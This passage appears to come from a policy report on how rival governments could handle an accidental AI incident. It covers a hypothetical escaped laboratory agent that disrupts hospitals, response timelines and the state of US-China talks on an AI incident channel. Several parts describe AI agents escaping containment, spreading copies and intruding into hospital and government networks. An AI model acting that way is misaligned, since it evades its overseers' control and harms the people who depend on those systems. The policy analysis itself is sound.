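| Up to 4 hours | Sent indicators that match B's records and begun to halt the agent | Defends its networks, asks questions and does not retaliate |
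| 4 to 24 hours | Sent the promised update, listed the copies it has stopped and sealed the logs | Continues its restraint |
| 1 to 10 days | Sent daily updates and let an examiner start work | Extends its restraint one day at a time |
| After 10 days | Passed on the examiner's first findings | Closes the crisis, agrees to a short extension, or treats the case as a dispute |

The ten-day limit is a judgement based on one case. OpenAI took ten days from the start of the July intrusion to acknowledge its models' role, Tom's Hardware notes. A government that receives a direct enquiry would probably find the laboratory sooner, but it could take longer if the agent used servers in several countries. When a stage expires, B may choose a response but does not have to retaliate.

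Some events should end the restraint early, such as an attack by A's forces, or evidence that someone in A is still directing the intrusion after A has promised to stop it. A newly discovered copy of the agent should not end the restraint if A reports the copy immediately and helps to stop it. The schedule would be too slow if the agent had disabled B's missile warning system. B might then have only minutes, and A would have to halt the agent and show visibly that its forces were not preparing to attack, for example by turning its ships away.

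### Does restraint reward attackers?

A clever attacker could meet every condition in the first stage and use the four hours to steal more data or prepare a second strike. The schedule limits the gain because B keeps closing accounts and searching its networks during those hours, and its navy is on guard. To get a longer pause, the attacker has to give up access, seal records that could expose it and admit an examiner. It could prepare convincing false records, but it would need to do so before the operation and keep everyone involved quiet.

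B also loses little by delaying a cyber or economic response. The United Kingdom took at least four months to publicly blame Russia for the attacks on its 2020 list. If B establishes after a week that A attacked its hospitals, it can still impose sanctions or respond in other ways, but mistaken retaliation is much harder to undo.

The objection is strongest when an intrusion weakens B's ability to defend itself. If B's port cranes and fuel pumps fail at the same time as its hospitals, a few hours of waiting could decide whether its fleet can leave harbour. The protocol will be least persuasive to a state that fears losing its forces in those first hours. No schedule removes the risk from waiting, but B can reduce it by preparing back-up systems and by making clear that delaying retaliation does not limit its defence against an armed attack.

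### Would an accepted excuse invite carelessness?

Another objection is that companies and intelligence services will take greater risks if they know that other governments accept accident as an explanation. A protocol should therefore separate whether A intended the harm from whether A or the laboratory is responsible for it. Even if an honest account shows that A did not intend the harm, the laboratory can still be liable for negligence.

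For example, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI did not intend the July intrusion but had early warning signs. California's attorney general is suing to hold the company responsible. Under the federal bill, penalties would depend partly on a company's good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure. Laboratories would then still have a reason to prevent accidents, and another reason to report them.

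Repeated claims should also become less effective. Payne built this into his simulated nuclear crises by giving each model a separate record of its rival's major deceptions, which faded only slowly. He did so because people build trust gradually but can lose it through one dramatic betrayal. B could also keep a record of honest accidents. After a second escape from the same laboratory within a year, B might ask A to suspend similar tests until an outside examiner has checked the controls.

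These replies work less well for intelligence services. A spy agency that loses control of an AI agent is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and its government may hide the case to protect other operations. For the American programme of private cyber operations, Just Security recommends reports to congressional committees when an AI operation exceeds its limits, and stronger penalties for negligence. The reports might let some legislators notice a pattern, but a rival government would not see them.

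### How should the crisis end?

The two governments should continue their response even after the agent appears inactive. Gruetzemacher says responders must eliminate the threat before relaxing containment, because otherwise the incident can restart under the same conditions. California's proposal would lift a halt order once the imminent danger has passed, which could be too early if a dormant copy remains. OpenAI needed six extra days to stop the last version of its research model, which suggests that B should keep its blocks in place for at least a week after the last known activity, and longer if the laboratory has not finished its search.

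Restarting can happen in steps. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer (2026). After the hospital incident, the laboratory might first run the model without a network connection, then resume its tests under closer monitoring. A should tell B before each step, so that B does not mistake new activity for a second attack.

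A and B can end the crisis without agreeing on its cause. The two desks could sign a short record stating when the agent last acted, which copies A has stopped, when B will remove its blocks, and when both navies will return to normal readiness. The record should also list the facts still in dispute and who will examine them. If either side finds new evidence, it can reopen the case through the same desks.

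A joint review can begin once the hospitals are working again. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem in July and published its own findings a month later. Two rivals could use the same arrangement, with the victim writing the first account and the sender adding what its own records show. If they disagree, they can set out both versions side by side. They should review both the technical failure and how they handled the crisis, including when A's laboratory first had a warning sign, how long each message took, and whether B came close to retaliating.

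For the recovery phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for failures without punishing the people involved. This makes staff more likely to be honest, but it is difficult to achieve if they may have to testify in a lawsuit. The governments could let courts use the original logs but agree, as far as their laws allow, not to pass on what staff told the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues also recommend regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. A and B could replay the hospital case using the real sequence of messages, with A's officers playing B's admirals, who must decide each hour whether to keep waiting.

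## How much have the United States and China settled so far?

The United States and China have not published a crisis protocol, and they cannot rehearse one until they have written it. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to an American official, their presidents have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The two governments may have settled more in private.

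### From Lima to Washington

The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Former US official Ryan Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because diplomats had not prepared for it and the two sides expected different agendas.

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems that inform it. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, people controlled the launch decision, and the danger came from a false warning.

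Official AI talks resumed only after Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. Neither government's summary of that summit explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In early September, Xiao wrote that Beijing had still not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue, so the United States was shaping many of the proposals.

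One of these American proposals was the incident channel, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters about the proposal on 20 September, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). A week later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the channel was closer to the American approach than to China's own. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, but said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

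The two economic teams placed the AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations, with Bessent and He in charge. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes China's Ministry of Commerce as saying that the teams held a first session during their September talks.

### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its list of results the next day. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the official English version of the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

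| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | They "agree to establish" one for AI incidents |

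Apart from the name, the two texts are so similar that the negotiators probably drafted them together. Both describe a channel that the governments have yet to set up. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own text kept "AI".

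The Chinese list ends with a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If A's destroyer shot down B's patrol aircraft, this memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because it would connect the people who command the ships. The two governments would have to decide which channel an officer should use when an AI weapon misfires.

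Trump set limits on cooperation the day after the White House published its text. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was not looking to "open it up" to China while the United States was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). An incident channel doesn't require the United States to do either, since a useful warning can leave out the details of the model.

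### What happened in November?

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to the purpose of a crisis protocol. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). More than six weeks after the summit, he was still describing these measures as plans.

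Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also reported a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration's four points, published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), do not mention AI.

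The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" that day and had earlier told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

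Bessent's account is plausible, because it goes only a little further than the 2024 statement and fits Xi's public remarks. But the two phrases in the interview mean different things. "Any military decisions" would cover a ship's defence system firing at a single aircraft, while "major military actions" might not. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In a dispute, Washington could cite only Bessent's recollection, and Beijing could say Xi had agreed to something more general.

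A clear written promise would also leave much of the accident problem unsolved. The officer on A's destroyer who accepts the computer's wrong label is a human involved in the decision, as were the Patriot crews of 2003. The promise could even make the accident harder to explain. If A says the system fired by itself, it admits to breaking the agreement, but if it says an officer approved the shot, B may conclude that A meant to fire. A would need to be able to say that an officer approved the shot because the system had misidentified the target, and B would need a reason to believe it.

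Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear rules about which decisions people must make. Liao also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could write some together in the dialogue, since invented scenarios need not reveal either side's real systems.

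The understanding does not apply to the hospital case at all, because a private laboratory's escaped agent involves no military decision.

In the same interview, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That is wrong, since American models carried out the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions. The assumption is also troubling because Bessent, as the American head of the dialogue, might have to help decide whether an unexplained intrusion was an accident.

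### What a working protocol still lacks

The table lists what a crisis protocol would need and what the two governments had made public on each point by early December 2026.

| Element | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | The terms "AI incidents" and "SI incidents" | No definition |
| Trigger for a warning | Washington's proposal covered incidents that could affect national security; Bessent later said "serious incidents" | American statements only |
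| Deadline | Nothing | Open |
| Host | Bessent and He lead the dialogue; neither government has named an office for the channel | Half settled |
| Content of the message | Nothing | Open |
| Evidence | Nothing | Open |
| Conduct until the cause is known | A planned military memorandum on crisis communication, with no published text | Promise only |
| Tests of the channel | Nothing | Open |
| Reporting by companies | No joint commitment; each country has its own rules | Open |

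There is also no public start date. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted the absence of one in September.

American experts disagree about how serious an incident would probably have to be to trigger a warning. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyber attack that shuts down a hospital, which is almost the same as the hospital case. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had entered a Chinese one instead, a warning would have been required under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

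Suppose A and B in the hospital case are the United States and China, and the agent escapes tonight. The laboratory could call the White House's AI unit, as Anthropic did in October, and Bessent could telephone He. This is an improvement on 2024, when no pair of senior officials was publicly in charge of the subject. But both men are economic officials, and neither commands a fleet or runs a computer emergency team. Neither has a published rule on what to say or how soon, and He might also need instructions from Xi before replying.

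Putting the dialogue under the trade talks has the advantage that Bessent and He have strong economic reasons to stay in touch, whereas China has often cut military contacts during disputes. But a trade dispute could now disrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce expires in January, and in November China threatened to retaliate against new American restrictions on advanced chips. If the truce collapses, the two men responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs. A staffed office that does not depend on them would be more likely to keep responding.

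### Can a thin channel grow?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations can accommodate at present, VOA reports. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and this competition complicates cooperation. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

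This argument is stronger for some parts of a protocol than for others. Competition gives both sides a reason to withhold logs and details of unreleased models, but much less reason to refuse to exchange telephone numbers, test the line every day or agree on what "contained" means. They could fill several rows of the table without revealing anything that would help the other catch up.

Some of the resistance comes from within the United States. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns Washington against drifting towards enforceable limits on American AI companies, because rivals could use them to catch up. A duty to report accidents would not limit what a company may build, but it would be a new legal obligation, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. If Triolo is right that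 the channel needs mandatory company reporting first, American politics may be as big an obstacle as Chinese distrust.

Other specialists see a modest start as normal. Xiao would start with emergency contact points, and also suggests that the two countries identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The protected categories could supply part of the missing trigger, because a duty officer can check whether a hospital or a power station is on a list much faster than they can estimate the damage. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, describes the September dialogue as only a beginning and proposes that the two countries set up mechanisms for risk warnings and incident notices and draw red lines around dangerous behaviour.

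Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had the lowest expectations. He thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The article appeared on 25 September, hours before the White House published its account, and describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

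So far, events fit McGuire's view slightly better. In the ten weeks after the Washington summit, the two governments added general promises of cooperation and an unwritten understanding about weapons, but published no details of the channel. Ten weeks is a short time, though. After agreeing on a cyber hotline in September 2015, the two countries took until mid-2016 to settle its procedures. Hass also says that progress in the unofficial US-China dialogue on AI has been uneven, with sudden advances after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

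Some evidence suggests that the talks can survive a dispute. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The US Commerce Department announced its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still received Trump warmly. His warmth may reflect the two men's personal relationship, which would not help a duty officer handling a crisis under their successors.

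The next opportunity for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Without a treaty, the two governments could settle two rows of the table by each naming an office for the channel and agreeing on a date for the first test message.

### Who would warn other countries?

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have covered OpenAI's breach of the Australian portal. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told ABC News that the channel sets a precedent other countries may follow, but a separate agreement for every pair of countries would take many years.

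On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, among other subjects, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It could give more countries a claim to be told about accidents that affect them. But disclosure can come months after an accident, so the compact would need a separate requirement to send urgent warnings. Many countries, including Tonga, are also outside the G20.

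A worldwide arrangement would face opposition from Washington. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", while China wants the United Nations to lead. David Edelman, another former US official, told Brookings that many people around the world want a single body to handle concerns about AI. He said someone at a UN conference in Geneva had suggested an agency like the one for nuclear energy. He doubted that international organisations could keep up with the technology, and noted that intergovernmental bodies generally leave out companies.

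In the meantime, the United States and China could each promise to use the UN directory of cyber contacts to warn any third country whose networks an AI agent has entered.
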